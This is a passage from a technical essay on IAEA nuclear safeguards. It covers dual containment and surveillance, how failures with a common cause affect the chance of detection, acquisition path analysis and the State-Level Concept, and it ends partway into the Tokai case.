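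The difficulty lies in the inputs, as shown by a simple fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to combinations of smaller failures. Suppose a seal misses a certain act of tampering with probability 0.01, a camera misses it with probability 0.05, and some event defeats both with probability 0.002. The probability that both miss is then about 0.002 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The shared event accounts for four-fifths of this total, so doubling its probability would raise the total by four-fifths, whereas doubling the seal's miss probability would raise it by only a fifth. An analyst is also likely to have the least data on the shared event.

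Yellin, from the IAEA, and Walford, from the ESARDA group, discussed guidelines for deciding when inspectors need to remeasure material under containment and surveillance. The IAEA was relying more on devices because it had more facilities to cover and some material was inaccessible or would take too much effort to verify. Walford (1989) argued in *The Need to Formalise the Performance of C/S Systems* that developing new devices and integrated systems would not be enough to make containment and surveillance more effective and credible.

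The question was still open in the 2000s. According to Richter, the ESARDA group worked on the performance and assurance of the equipment in the late 1980s and had started to revisit the subject by the time he wrote. So researchers had methods, but no accepted figure that an inspector could multiply by the result of a material balance.

### Two devices on every path

Under the IAEA's design rule, single C/S covers each plausible diversion path with at least one device, and dual C/S covers each path with two. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA requires that the two devices be "functionally independent and … not subject to a common tampering or failure mode". Its examples are two different types of seal, or seals plus surveillance. A backup of the same type also protects against random breakdowns, but the IAEA describes this separately, as redundancy.

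A design flaw affects every copy of a device. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a state knows how to defeat a certain type of seal without leaving evidence. If inspectors put two seals of that type on a container, the chance that the state can defeat both is still 5%. If they use two types with unrelated flaws, and the chance is 5% for each type, the chance that the state can defeat both is 0.25%.

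Functional independence also limits how engineers can connect devices. Richter describes systems that reduce data by recording an image only when a monitor detects radiation. If the monitor misses a removal, the camera misses it too, and the two devices amount to one. A camera that also takes pictures at fixed intervals avoids this. The surveillance system that Sandia expected to replace the older cameras has four channels, each with its own triggers and picture intervals, so it can take both triggered and timed pictures.

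The rule applies to each path separately, so counting the devices on a container is not enough. Two seals on a cask's lid cover removal through the lid, but not through a hole in the body. A camera may cover both paths, but it can't see the bottom of the cask. As a remedy, the IAEA's 2022 glossary describes sealing the cask to an immovable object. Inspectors then know that nobody has moved it, and don't have to lift it to examine the underside.

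In its slides, Sandia says containment is as important as the seal that closes it but has received too little attention. Operators choose the storage containers, and Sandia raises the question of how inspectors can verify a container they don't own. Researchers have tried several methods, including measuring a weld's magnetic and electrical properties, which change if someone cuts or redoes the weld.

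The 2022 glossary shortens the definition of dual C/S. It keeps the purpose, which is to increase confidence and reduce remeasurement where verification is difficult, but omits the words about functional independence and common failure modes. The glossary has no legal status, so the omission does not show that the IAEA has relaxed the requirement, but readers now need the older edition to learn what makes two devices count as dual.

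Larrimore, who helped write the IAEA's Safeguards Criteria of 1991, recalls that the first two years of experience with dual C/S were positive. The agency had refined the rules for dual C/S by 1996. Larrimore says the criteria are still used in some states.

### What follows from each result

The IAEA grades the results of containment and surveillance in words instead of probabilities. Its 2001 glossary distinguishes three outcomes.

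| Result | When it applies | What inspectors do |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | The device worked as specified, its data confirm the operator's declarations, and there is no evidence of tampering | Rely on the earlier measurement |
| Not acceptable | For example, a seal is broken or the lights went out | Follow up as the safeguards approach for the facility prescribes |
| Inconclusive | For example, a normal operation that the operator declared in advance interfered with the device | Look for other evidence covering that period |

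With dual C/S, the result is acceptable only if both devices pass. If surveillance of an area fails, inspectors can re-establish the inventory there with an interim verification, which need not cover all the material in the plant.

Requiring both devices to pass makes tampering harder, because the state has to defeat both. It also raises the chance that the test fails for innocent reasons. If each device has a 5% chance of an innocent failure between inspections, and the failures are independent, there is a 9.75% chance that at least one fails but only a 0.25% chance that both do. Dual cover therefore reduces remeasurement only if inspectors rely on the surviving device when the other failed for an innocent reason.

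While inspectors rely on one device, the state has to defeat only that one, just as under single cover. The IAEA limits how long this can last by requiring notification by the fastest means available when a seal or camera has been compromised or may have to be.

### A sealed cask of spent fuel

Spent fuel in a dry cask shows why the IAEA takes these precautions. Argonne describes casks that hold up to 33 fuel assemblies from a pressurised water reactor. If each assembly contains 4 kg of plutonium, the cask holds more than 16 significant quantities, and a diverter needs only two assemblies to obtain one significant quantity.

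Inspectors verify the assemblies in the pond, where they can still see and measure them individually. The operator then loads the cask, and inspectors seal it before it leaves for the store. In the layout Argonne describes, each cask has two types of seal, and cameras have a clear view of all the casks. On later visits, inspectors replace a random selection of seals to check for tampering. If the results are acceptable, the measurements from the pond remain valid and the cask stays closed.

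Suppose a store has 80 such casks, and each seal has a 1% chance of accidental damage in a year, independently of the others. The calculation excludes the cameras.

| Seals on each cask | Casks per year with at least one damaged seal | Casks per year with no intact seal |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Two of different types | 1.6 | 0.008 |

With one seal per cask, inspectors would have to re-establish what is inside a cask almost every year. With two, they would have to do so about once in 125 years, although they would deal with twice as many casks with a damaged seal. If one seal accident in 20 damages both seals on a cask, for example because a crane strikes the lid, they would have to re-establish the contents of a cask about once in 21 years.

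Adding the cameras gives every cask a third device, but a single power cut can remove it from all 80 at once.

If both forms of cover fail, inspectors have to verify the cask again, and they have no good way to do so. The IAEA takes a gamma-ray "fingerprint" when a cask or basket goes into dry storage and can compare it with a later one. But the outer assemblies block most of the radiation from the inner ones, and neighbouring casks interfere with neutron measurements. Argonne concludes that detecting the removal of only some of the fuel is very difficult. Two missing assemblies would be 6% of the contents, and a diverter would prefer to take them from the middle.

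The fingerprint also changes with age. Inspectors confirm that a sealed silo contains spent fuel by looking for the gamma rays of caesium-137, which loses half its activity every 30 years. After 50 years, less than a third of the original signal is left. An analyst can correct for the decay of one isotope, but the mixture in the fuel also changes, so the comparison is less certain. Some casks for Canadian-type fuel have a hollow tube that inspectors can lower a detector into, and Argonne recommends designing other casks with remeasurement in mind.

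A long storage period is a common failure mode. Argonne warns that a dual system could fail if the facility is very old, and recommends a plan to replace the equipment periodically. Two devices from different manufacturers may share no flaw when new, but after 50 years in the same place, both have old seals, cables and electronics.

### What the IAEA tests

Before inspectors can use a device routinely, it has to pass several evaluations. Richter lists four.

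| Evaluation | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Qualification tests | Whether the device works under the expected conditions, including radiation |
| Vulnerability analysis by a third party | Whether someone could alter the hardware, firmware or data |
| Acceptance tests | Whether the device meets its requirements and inspectors can use it easily |
| Field tests | Whether it works in a real facility |

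Reliability means working without failure while inspectors are away. That period was typically three months when Richter wrote, and it can be years for a seal. The IAEA and Euratom use common criteria for qualification tests, which saves effort. But if the criteria omit a condition that occurs in real plants, different devices that all passed the tests may all fail under that condition.

Authentication shows that data come from the device and that nobody has changed them. Sandia distinguishes authenticating the data, preferably with a digital signature created at the sensor, from authenticating the equipment, which means verifying that it is the right device and still works as designed. Both are necessary because a signature proves that an image came from a certain camera, but not that the image shows the real scene. The IAEA therefore puts cameras in sealed enclosures whose surfaces would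 show signs of tampering.

Vulnerability assessors look for ways an opponent could get past these protections. An Australian team assessed the digital camera module that the IAEA adopted in the late 1990s. Richter recommends that assessors examine the entire system, not only its security algorithm. Assessors can find weaknesses for engineers to fix, but their work doesn't yield a probability. Even if a team finds no way through in three months, a state with more people and several years may find one.

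The trial results in Richter's history of the equipment mostly concern reliability and workload. A counter for spent fuel bundles, installed at a Canadian-type reactor in 1975, ran for years without failure. A Canadian system that stored pictures from several cameras on video discs needed so much maintenance that engineers replaced it. Two ultrasonic seals, one European and one American, performed successfully in tests at the Kahl reactor in Germany. A film scanner from about 1981 detected scene changes well in quiet areas, but in busy ones it often filled its disc and stopped.

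The scanner's results illustrate why a camera has no single detection probability. Richter considers optical surveillance most effective in storage areas where few of the operator's activities look like a removal. In a busy loading hall, the same camera records many more innocent movements that inspectors have to examine, and a diverter can choose when to act.

### Equipment shared with operators and Euratom

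The IAEA sometimes shares devices with a facility operator, a state or a regional inspectorate such as Euratom. Under its 2022 glossary, it needs an arrangement for each kind of joint use, with procedures that protect the independence of its activities and conclusions. It has to authorise the equipment for the specific case. It also identifies security-critical components, and it can't draw independent conclusions from the data if someone has compromised one of them.

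Operators may also do some of the work. In Richter's example, they attach electronic seals to spent fuel casks while a camera records them. This saves an inspector's visit, but the seal is only as trustworthy as the camera's record of its attachment. A camera failure while the seal is being attached therefore undermines both devices until inspectors have checked the seal themselves.

These conditions protect the IAEA's freedom to reach its own conclusion, but they don't make two inspectorates' results statistically independent. Suppose the IAEA and Euratom each review images from one camera, which fails to record a removal with probability 0.1. If the camera does record it, each inspectorate overlooks it with probability 0.2, independently of the other. Each inspectorate's overall probability of missing the removal is then 0.28. Treating their results as independent would give a probability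 of about 0.078 that both miss it, but the correct figure is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.136. Having a third inspectorate review the same images could not reduce this below 0.1, the probability that the camera fails to record the removal.

### What tests of single devices cannot show

If a seal or camera passes 299 independent tests without a miss, a laboratory can say with 95% confidence that its miss probability under those conditions is below 1%. If both devices pass such a series and their misses are independent, the probability that both miss is below 0.01%. But the separate tests alone only support a bound of 1%, because the two devices might miss on the same occasions. To demonstrate 0.01% directly, the laboratory would have to test them together 29,956 times without a joint miss.

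Maintenance can make outages coincide even when the devices break down independently. Suppose each of two devices breaks down once every five years on average and stays out of action until inspectors next service it, which they do every 90 days. Each device is then out of action about 2.5% of the time, and multiplying gives a probability of 0.00061 that both are out at once.

| When inspectors service the devices | Average probability that both are out | Probability on the worst day |
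|---|---|---|
| Both on the same visit | 0.00081 | 0.0024 |
| On alternate visits, 45 days apart | 0.00051 | 0.0012 |

The chance that both devices have failed is higher when inspectors service them on the same visit, because both failure probabilities then peak together, just before the next visit. A diverter who acts at that point has four times the chance of finding both devices failed that multiplication would give. Servicing the devices on alternate visits halves that chance but requires inspectors to come twice as often.

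Remote status reports are a cheaper remedy. If the devices report their condition frequently and the IAEA repairs every fault within five days, the probability that both are out of service at the same time falls below one in 100,000, provided they break down independently. The IAEA uses such reports to detect malfunctions and tampering early enough to meet its timeliness goals. The reports can't help if the fault also cuts the connection and the state refuses to let technicians in.

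Testing the devices together in a realistic installation can reveal some shared failures, such as the loss of a common power supply or a seal reader that disrupts a camera. The IAEA requires engineers to validate the integration of components even when each has already passed on its own. This validation covers the connections the engineers know about, but not interference by a state that controls the building, the electricity and the inspectors' access, and that has years to study both devices. To account for such interference, the IAEA has to rely on specialists' judgement of what the state could do and which paths are plausible enough to need two devices.

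## Expert judgement and acquisition path analysis for a whole state

The IAEA relies even more on expert judgement when it assesses a whole state. A state that wants plutonium or highly enriched uranium could take it from a sealed cask, but it could also import it secretly or make it in a plant that inspectors don't know about, as Iraq tried to do before 1991.

The IAEA's response is the State-Level Concept. The *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (IAEA, 2014) describes this as applying safeguards in a way that considers all of a state's nuclear activities and capabilities together, within the scope of its safeguards agreement. For each state, the agency writes a State-level safeguards approach, an internal document that sets out what inspectors need to detect there and which measures they can use. The number of states with one rose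 from 53 in 2014 to 130 in 2018 (IAEA, 2019) and 131 in 2019 (IAEA, 2020). Measured in significant quantities, those 131 states held 97% of the safeguarded material in countries whose agreements cover all their nuclear material.

Before this, inspectors worked mainly from the Safeguards Criteria, which specify how often and how thoroughly to check each type of facility. The criteria, written in the 1980s, drew on study of how a state might divert material, but they listed activities without giving their purpose. As a result, the IAEA says, inspectors concentrated on completing the list. A State-level approach starts from those purposes. The criteria remain the main basis for checks at declared facilities in states where the IAEA has not yet concluded that all nuclear material is in peaceful use.

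### Two complete inventories and a missing quantity

Checking every plant separately can fail even if every check is perfect. Sanborn gives an example in *A Method for Assessing Safeguards Effectiveness* (*Journal of Nuclear Materials Management*, 2015). One plant purifies uranium oxide and ships it to a second plant, which makes fuel. Inspectors verify the first plant's inventory every April and the second's every September.

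In January, the state takes some uranium from the purification plant. In February, the fuel plant reports feeding the same amount of oxide into its process, but secretly sends it back to the purification plant, which presents it as new product, so nothing is missing there in April. In June, the state secretly ships oxide from the purification plant to the fuel plant, so nothing is missing at the fuel plant in September. The state can repeat this every year, and the material unaccounted for is always zero at both plants.

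Neither plant has a gap when inspectors look, so the inventories could raise only false alarms. Yet if each inventory would detect a gap of this size with probability 0.9, an analyst who multiplied the two probabilities of a miss would calculate a combined detection probability of 0.99. Inspectors could prevent this borrowing, like other borrowing between plants, by checking both plants at the same time. They could also monitor what the fuel plant actually feeds into its process.

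Sanborn recommends that analysts write down statements that together prove that any diversion would cause an anomaly, then look for ways each statement could be false. For a store of sealed containers, one statement is that removing a container changes the count, which is false if a dummy container replaces it. Another is that removing material from a container damages the seal, which is false if the material is removed through a hole in the container wall. The method gives no probability, but it shows which assumptions a probability would depend on.

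### How the IAEA analyses paths

Acquisition path analysis covers the routes by which a state could obtain weapon-usable material, including routes that use secret plants. It doesn't cover building the weapon. The IAEA gives the example of a state with a declared uranium conversion plant and a declared research reactor. The state could divert uranium from the conversion plant, make it into targets in a secret workshop, irradiate the targets in the reactor to produce plutonium, and separate the plutonium in a secret reprocessing plant.

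For each of these four steps, the IAEA sets a technical objective, such as detecting misuse of the reactor to irradiate undeclared targets, and then selects measures to meet it. Accountancy and inspections can detect diversion of declared material. Inspectors also check that a facility's design matches the declaration, to detect misuse. To detect secret plants, the agency relies on open sources and, where the state has accepted an additional protocol to its agreement, on broader access.

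| Stage | What analysts do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| List the paths | Combine declared facilities with possible secret plants and imports | Judgement of what is technically plausible |
| Assess the steps | Estimate how difficult each step is for this state and how long it would take | Judgement, informed by the state's known plants and skills |
| Set and rank technical objectives | Decide which steps matter most | Judgement within common rules |
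| Choose measures | Decide how often and how thoroughly to apply them | Calculation for sampling and accountancy, judgement for most other measures |
| Evaluate the results | Compare declarations, inspection results and outside information | Statistics for material balances, judgement for the state as a whole |

When ranking the objectives, the IAEA considers the state's technical capabilities, how close the material is to weapon use, how many paths the objective covers and how effectively the agency can address it. The agency can work efficiently by focusing on steps that many paths share. In the IAEA's example, a state that already had secret plutonium-bearing fuel could skip the conversion plant and the reactor, but it would still need to reprocess the fuel.

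A State evaluation group, made up of IAEA staff with different expertise, then assesses all the information about the state. The agency draws a conclusion once it has completed the necessary activities and found nothing that "in its judgement" would be a safeguards concern. It states the conclusion in words and does not give a probability that the state has no secret programme.

### Performance targets for steps and paths

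A technical objective specifies what inspectors should detect, but not how likely they should be to detect it. The IAEA now adds performance targets to specify that likelihood. In *Performance Targets for Safeguards Effectiveness at the State Level* (2019), Goodman, Adams and Lockwood, who all worked for the United States government, link the credibility of the IAEA's conclusions about a state to its ability to plan effective safeguards.

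The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2022) lists 15 top-priority capabilities for which the agency wanted outside help. One was the ability to derive the frequency and intensity of verification from performance targets "and to determine detection probabilities". In the same document, the agency also requests statistical methods to assess the detection probability that safeguards actually achieve, both for single facilities and for whole states.

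By 2026, the IAEA had a software tool for the planning part. *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) describes how an evaluation group uses the tool to analyse a state's paths and apply the agency's coverage goals to them in a standard way. To meet the goal for a path, the group sets performance targets for the technical objectives for the path's steps. The tool then gives the minimum frequency and intensity of the measures needed to meet those targets.

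How high the detection target for each step must be depends on how the steps' detection probabilities combine. Detecting any one step exposes the whole path. For example, if a path has three steps with detection probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the misses are independent, the IAEA misses all three with probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.28. It therefore detects the path with probability 0.72.

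Without that assumption, an analyst can guarantee a combined detection probability of only 0.5, the largest of the three values. If no two measures ever succeed in the same case, the combined probability is the sum of the three values, which is 1.

The same government plans and conceals every step, so its secrecy can cause detection to fail at all of them. Suppose this secrecy defeats every measure in 30% of cases, and the misses are independent in the rest. The overall detection probabilities for the individual steps are still 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

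| Assumption about the misses | Detection probability for the path |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.72 |
| Secrecy defeats every measure in 30% of cases, otherwise independent | 0.62 |
| Nothing known about dependence | 0.5 to 1 |

A state that knows its secrecy is that good faces no risk of detection on this path, whatever the average.

The choice of assumption also affects where extra effort should go. Raising the second step's detection probability from 0.5 to 0.7 raises the guaranteed value for the path to 0.7, and the value under independence to 0.83. Raising the first step's from 0.2 to 0.4 leaves the guaranteed value at 0.5, although the value under independence rises to 0.79. Planners who doubt independence should therefore make sure that each path has at least one step they can detect reliably.

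These calculations treat each measure as giving a yes-or-no result. An evaluation group can do better by considering weak signs together. An unusual purchase and a new building may each have an innocent explanation, but together they might justify a request for access. The group could then expose a path even though no single measure had detected a step. The figures in the table do not include this possibility.

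### Paths as a network

Listner, Niemeyer and colleagues (2015) present a formal alternative in *Acquisition Path Analysis Quantified*, published in the same issue as Sanborn's article. They aim to treat states differently where their capabilities differ, using a procedure that others can inspect and repeat. They criticise earlier approaches because the reasoning was in words or the workings were hidden.

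Analysts first draw a network. Its points are forms of material, such as natural uranium, reactor fuel or separated plutonium, and its arrows are the processes that turn one form into another or bring material into the network. The four kinds of process are diversion from a declared facility, misuse of a declared facility, processing in a secret facility and undeclared import. If a state has no enrichment plant, analysts delete the arrows for misusing one, but they keep the arrows for secret enrichment in every state's network.

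Experts then grade every process from 0 (very attractive) to 3 (very unattractive) for technical difficulty, time and cost. The average of the three grades is the weight of that process's arrow. A computer program finds every path that ends in weapon-usable material and adds up the weights along each one, and a lower total means a more attractive path.

The last stage is a game between the state and the inspectors. The state can comply or choose any path, and the inspectors choose a combination of technical objectives that they can afford. To find the probability that the inspectors miss a path, the model multiplies the non-detection probabilities for every step on the path and every objective in the combination:

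β(path) = ∏ β(step, objective).

The article calls this the "product rule for probabilities". The rule requires independence, both between the steps and between any two objectives that cover the same step, but the article does not state this. The formula would give 0.72 for the path with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

The program looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. It repeats the calculation for different budgets to find the cheapest plan that reaches a given level of effectiveness. *Acquisition Path Analysis Modeling Using the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (Stein, Rezniczek and colleagues, 2016) applied the approach to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran.

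### A case study with 2,060 paths

Listner and colleagues tested the method on an invented state with a large civil nuclear industry. Experts supplied the attractiveness grades, costs and detection probabilities. The program found 2,060 plausible paths, and the researchers selected 21 for the game.

They also calculated the detection probability needed to deter the state from each of the 21 paths. The formula is again d/(d + b), where d is the state's gain from an undetected violation and b its loss from a detected one. The model sets d to 1 for the most attractive path. For any other path, d is the length of the most attractive path divided by the length of the path in question. The IAEA has aimed for a detection probability of 90% at the most sensitive facilities, so the model requires 90% for the most attractive path, which makes b equal to 1/9.

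| Rank | Path | Length | Gain d | Required detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Import highly enriched uranium | 2.33 | 1.00 | 90% |
| 5 | Divert low-enriched uranium and enrich it further in the declared plant | 3.00 | 0.78 | 88% |
| 14 | Divert feed material and enrich it in a secret plant | 4.33 | 0.54 | 83% |
| 125 | Divert uranium ore and process it in three secret steps | 6.00 | 0.39 | 78% |
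| 1,509 | Eight steps, four of them in secret plants | 12.00 | 0.19 | 64% |

The targets depend much more on the 90% required for the most attractive path than on the experts' grades. If an expert lowered one grade for the import path by a point, the target for the eight-step path would fall from 64% to 60%. If the IAEA required 50% instead of 90%, that target would fall to 16%. The 90% is a policy choice carried over from inspections of declared facilities.

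The product rule makes long paths look easy to cover. If the steps are independent, inspectors can reach 64% on the eight-step path with a detection probability of only 12% for each step. But if the four secret steps take place at one site, which inspectors either find or don't, those steps count as one chance of detection, leaving five on the path instead of eight. The detection probability for the path is then 47%, well below the target. If nothing is known about how the steps depend on each other, the guaranteed minimum for the path is 12%.

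The most attractive path has only one step, a secret import of highly enriched uranium, so combining detection probabilities across steps can't help. Inspectors would need a 90% chance of detecting that import to meet the path's target.

Of the 21 paths, five run entirely through declared facilities. The other 16 include at least one secret plant or import, where the detection probabilities are least certain. Earlier studies showed that the results depend heavily on the probability of detecting secret activities, so the researchers ran the game with several values of that probability.

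The results are reported as a percentage called effectiveness. It is 100% if the state complies and there are no false alarms, and 0% if the state violates the treaty with no chance of detection. Values in between are harder to interpret because they depend on a, the inspectors' loss from a detected violation on a scale where the loss from an undetected one is 1. Analysts can choose any value of a between the loss from a false alarm and 1. If the state violates the treaty and inspectors detect this with probability 0.9, effectiveness is 72% for a = 0.2 and 18% for a = 0.8, so effectiveness is not the probability of detection.

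### The chance of finding a secret plant

Inspectors can calculate a detection probability for a store because they know how many items it contains. They have no list of places where a secret plant might be, and evidence of a secret import could turn up anywhere in the world, so many specialists have considered it impossible to estimate the chance of detecting either. Listner, Canty and colleagues argue in a 2014 conference paper, *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, that the IAEA needs an estimate to justify how it divides its budget between declared facilities and the search for secret ones. They propose four ways to obtain one, as a starting point for discussion.

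The simplest method is analogy. Applying all the usual measures at a declared facility may give a detection probability of 90%, so the analyst assumes the same for secret facilities if the IAEA applies all the measures available there. If it applies half of them, the assumed probability is 45%. Listner and colleagues acknowledge that it is hardly possible to validate these numbers. The analogy is weak because the 90% for declared facilities comes from random samples of a known population.

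The scaling also conflicts with the rest of their model. If each half of the measures detects 45% of secret plants and both together detect 90%, the two halves never detect the same plant, which is the most favourable dependence possible. The model uses the product rule for paths, and under that rule two halves that each detect 45% would together detect about 70%.

The Bayesian approach starts with a prior probability that the state has, say, a secret enrichment plant, and updates it as information arrives. The IAEA's physical model describes every process that can lead to weapon-usable material and lists the signs each tends to produce. The analyst estimates how likely each sign is with and without the secret plant. Inspectors raise an alarm if the updated probability exceeds a threshold, and a simulation shows how often they would miss a real plant.

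Suppose a sign appears with probability 0.6 if there is a secret plant and 0.05 if there isn't. Each independent sign of this kind that appears multiplies the odds of a secret plant by 12.

| Prior probability | After one sign | After two independent signs | After two reports of the same sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 59% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 13% | 1.2% |

With a threshold of 50%, two independent signs would cause an alarm if the prior were 1%, but not if it were 0.1%. Two reports would cause no alarm with either prior if the second only repeated the first. An analyst who missed the repetition would count the same evidence twice. In this approach, assuming independence can lead to a false accusation as well as to overconfidence in detection.

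The prior is the main obstacle. Listner and colleagues write that, to avoid discrimination, the IAEA would have to use the same prior for every state, although this "hardly reflects reality".

The frequentist approach estimates the probability of missing a violation from past cases, by dividing the number of undetected violations by the number of all violations. This requires only counting, but Listner and colleagues point out that few violations are known. A more serious problem is that nobody can count violations that are still secret. If inspectors had detected five violations and missed three that never came to light, the estimate would be zero, when the correct figure for those eight cases is 3/8.

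The process approach divides the IAEA's analysis of information into five stages: planning, collecting, processing, analysing and disseminating. The analyst estimates the probability of an error at each stage and assumes that these errors are independent. Here the assumption is explicit. If any stage fails, the IAEA misses the secret plant, so the total non-detection probability is

β = 1 − (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)(1 − β₃)(1 − β₄)(1 − β₅).

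If each of the five stages has a 10% chance of error and the errors are independent, the IAEA misses the plant 41% of the time. Correlated errors would help in this case. If all five stages always failed together, the IAEA would miss the plant only 10% of the time, and if no two ever failed together, it would miss it 50% of the time. Correlation helps in a chain because one failed stage is enough to prevent detection, so further failures on the same occasion make no difference. It is harmful between steps on a path, where any single detection is enough and the inspectors need the other measures to work when one has failed.

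The process approach looks the most useful of the four, because the IAEA could test some of its inputs. For example, the IAEA could add invented evidence of a secret plant to an exercise and record how often analysts notice it. Such exercises would measure how well analysts handle evidence that reaches them, but not how often a state prevents evidence from appearing.

### The dispute over judgement

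The State-Level Concept became controversial among governments in 2012. Russia, the most prominent critic, objected that the IAEA was moving away from measurements that every state could understand towards subjective assessments, some of them based on intelligence from other governments. Russia argued that this could make safeguards political. Iran also objected to the use of outside intelligence. Critics also feared that two states with the same legal obligations might be treated differently because IAEA staff trusted one of them more.

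In September 2012 the General Conference, in which all member states vote, asked for an explanation. The IAEA responded with *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013). Member states still had questions, so the Secretariat, the agency's staff, held six technical meetings with them in the first seven months of 2014 and then published the supplementary document.

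In it, the IAEA replies that the concept creates no new rights or obligations. Path analysis considers what a state is technically able to do and makes no judgement about whether it intends to do it. Staff follow the same procedures for all states with the same type of agreement. They may take only six factors specific to a state into account:

- the type of agreement and the conclusion the IAEA has drawn
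- the state's nuclear industry and technical capabilities
- the capabilities of its own system for accounting for nuclear material
- the IAEA's ability to use certain measures there
- the nature and scope of the state's cooperation
- the IAEA's experience of applying safeguards there

The Secretariat describes all six factors as objective. That is convincing for the type of agreement or the existence of an enrichment plant, which anyone can check. It is less convincing for cooperation, because staff can count late reports and refused visas, but someone has to decide how much weight to give each.

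In its reply on intelligence, the IAEA says that the overwhelming majority of its information comes from states themselves and from its own activities, and that it reviews and validates the rest. Even so, a small amount of outside information could have a large effect on the conclusion about whether a state has a secret plant, because the state's own declarations are unlikely to reveal one. If several governments supply reports that come from one original source, the IAEA also has to establish during validation that the reports are not independent.

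The claim of non-discrimination is that every state goes through the same procedure, which can still lead to different inspections. Critics can call this unequal treatment. The Secretariat can answer that a state with a reprocessing plant has more paths to a weapon than a state without one, and that the older criteria also required more inspections where there was more sensitive material. This is a good answer as long as the differences come from technical capabilities, but it doesn't settle how much weight a state's past cooperation should have.

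The General Conference later welcomed the clarifications, according to a 2020 IAEA report. Discussion also continued outside the agency. NTI and CENESS's *The Future of IAEA Safeguards* describes a dialogue, organised by one American and one Russian non-governmental organisation, in which experts from both countries discussed the State-Level Concept, the use of outside information and how the IAEA reaches its conclusions.

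Formal models address part of the criticism, because a state could see and dispute the grade or probability that led to a result. Neither these models nor standard software removes the judgement, since experts still supply the grades. The IAEA could measure how much the results depend on the people involved by having two evaluation groups analyse the same state separately and comparing their paths, priorities and conclusions. Large differences would support the critics. Agreement would show that the method is consistent, although both groups could still be wrong for the same reason if they had the same training and read the same reports.

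## Operating records and cases in which several measures failed together

The IAEA could test its experts' estimates against a record of how often safeguards measures have failed, alone or together. Its staff report safeguards results every year to the Board of Governors, the 35 member states that oversee the agency. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2015* (IAEA, 2016) has sections on verification results, equipment and areas of difficulty, and appendices with data for each state. But the full report goes only to governments, and the staff ask the Board to release just the opening statement and a background summary to the public.

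### What the public part contains

Most of the figures in the background summary for 2015 measure effort. Inspectors carried out 2,118 inspections, 623 checks of facility designs and 64 visits under the broader access rights of the additional protocol. They spent 13,248 days in the field, including travel and rest. The material under safeguards came to 200,110 significant quantities.

The summary has no figures for how often inspectors met their goals, how much of the time cameras worked, how many surveillance reviews were inconclusive or how many accounting discrepancies remained open, so readers can't work out how often one measure failed, let alone two at once.

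It does describe one weakness that measures can share. Some states had no national system for nuclear accounting, and some national authorities lacked resources or were not independent of the operators they supervised. An operator's mistake can then reach the IAEA uncorrected, even though a second body has nominally checked it.

In a statement to the Board, the EU (2026) summarised the main conclusions of the newest report, which covers 2025.

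| | Report for 2015 | Report for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| States where the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use | 67 | 75 |
| States with an additional protocol where it was still evaluating this | 54 | 63 |
| Iran | Declared material in peaceful use | No conclusion on declared material that inspectors could not verify |
| Ukraine | All material in peaceful use | A narrower conclusion, because inspectors could not reach some material |
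| States with the old small quantities protocol | Declared material in peaceful use | No conclusion |

The last row involves small quantities protocols, which suspend most safeguards procedures in states with little or no nuclear material. The original version also frees the state from submitting an initial inventory and suspends the IAEA's right to inspect. At the end of 2015, 40 states had this version, and the IAEA drew a conclusion for each of them. By June 2025, only 13 had it. According to *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (IAEA, 2025), the agency can no longer draw a conclusion for such states, because of these limits and the 20 years they have had to update the protocol. The IAEA had no less evidence about these states than before, so the number of conclusions it draws depends partly on its own standards.

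A long run of reports with "no indication" of diversion is also weak evidence about detection probability. If states carried out five diversions in a decade and inspectors detected each with probability 0.1, the expected number of detections in that decade would be 0.5. It would be the same if states averaged one diversion every 20 years and inspectors were certain to detect it.

The IAEA has started to set itself more explicit standards, called performance targets. By mid-2025 it had used them to write or update its approaches for 45 states. For almost all of these states, the expected number of field activities stayed the same or fell. The agency describes the results as consistent and reproducible. This is useful evidence about how it plans inspections, but it does not show how often those inspections would detect a diversion.

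Individual cases say more about how measures fail together.

### Iraq before 1991: one declaration behind every measure

Until 1991, IAEA inspectors in Iraq checked the material Iraq had declared, mainly research reactor fuel at the Tuwaitha nuclear centre near Baghdad. They came about twice a year and found nothing missing. After the Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. They uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it in buildings at Tuwaitha the earlier inspectors had never entered.

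Iraq's programme was still far from producing enough material for a bomb. Its electromagnetic separators had made little more than a kilogram of low-enriched uranium, and Iraq had also secretly separated a few grams of plutonium.

Accountancy and inspections both missed the programme because Iraq's declaration determined which material the inspectors measured and which buildings they visited. Each measure was almost certain to miss an undeclared plant, so multiplying their miss probabilities would correctly have given a joint miss probability close to 1. An analyst would have gone wrong only by using the much lower miss probabilities for declared material.

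The checks on declared material still constrained Iraq. In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, Iraq began a crash project to extract highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel for a single bomb. Inspectors came that November and found the fuel in place. Iraq would have had to finish before a later visit revealed that fuel was missing, but the war stopped the project in January 1991. Inspectors visited every six months, so they would probably have discovered the missing fuel, but perhaps too late to prevent the bomb.

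The State-Level Concept and the additional protocol grew out of this failure, but a conclusion about declared material still does not cover what a state has failed to declare. In its report for 2015, the IAEA concluded that Syria's declared material remained in peaceful use, and it also recalled its assessment that a building destroyed at Dair Alzour was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared.

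### Tokai: plutonium that nobody could weigh

The Plutonium Fuel Production Facility at Tokai in Japan opened in 1988. Its automated machines made mixed-oxide fuel inside glove boxes, sealed enclosures that protect workers from plutonium. Powder stuck to the machines and the walls, and by 1994 this holdup had reached about 70 kg of plutonium, almost nine significant quantities. The Nuclear Control Institute made the figure public. The operator and the IAEA replied that the plutonium was not missing, because the accounts included it and instruments could detect it in the glove boxes.

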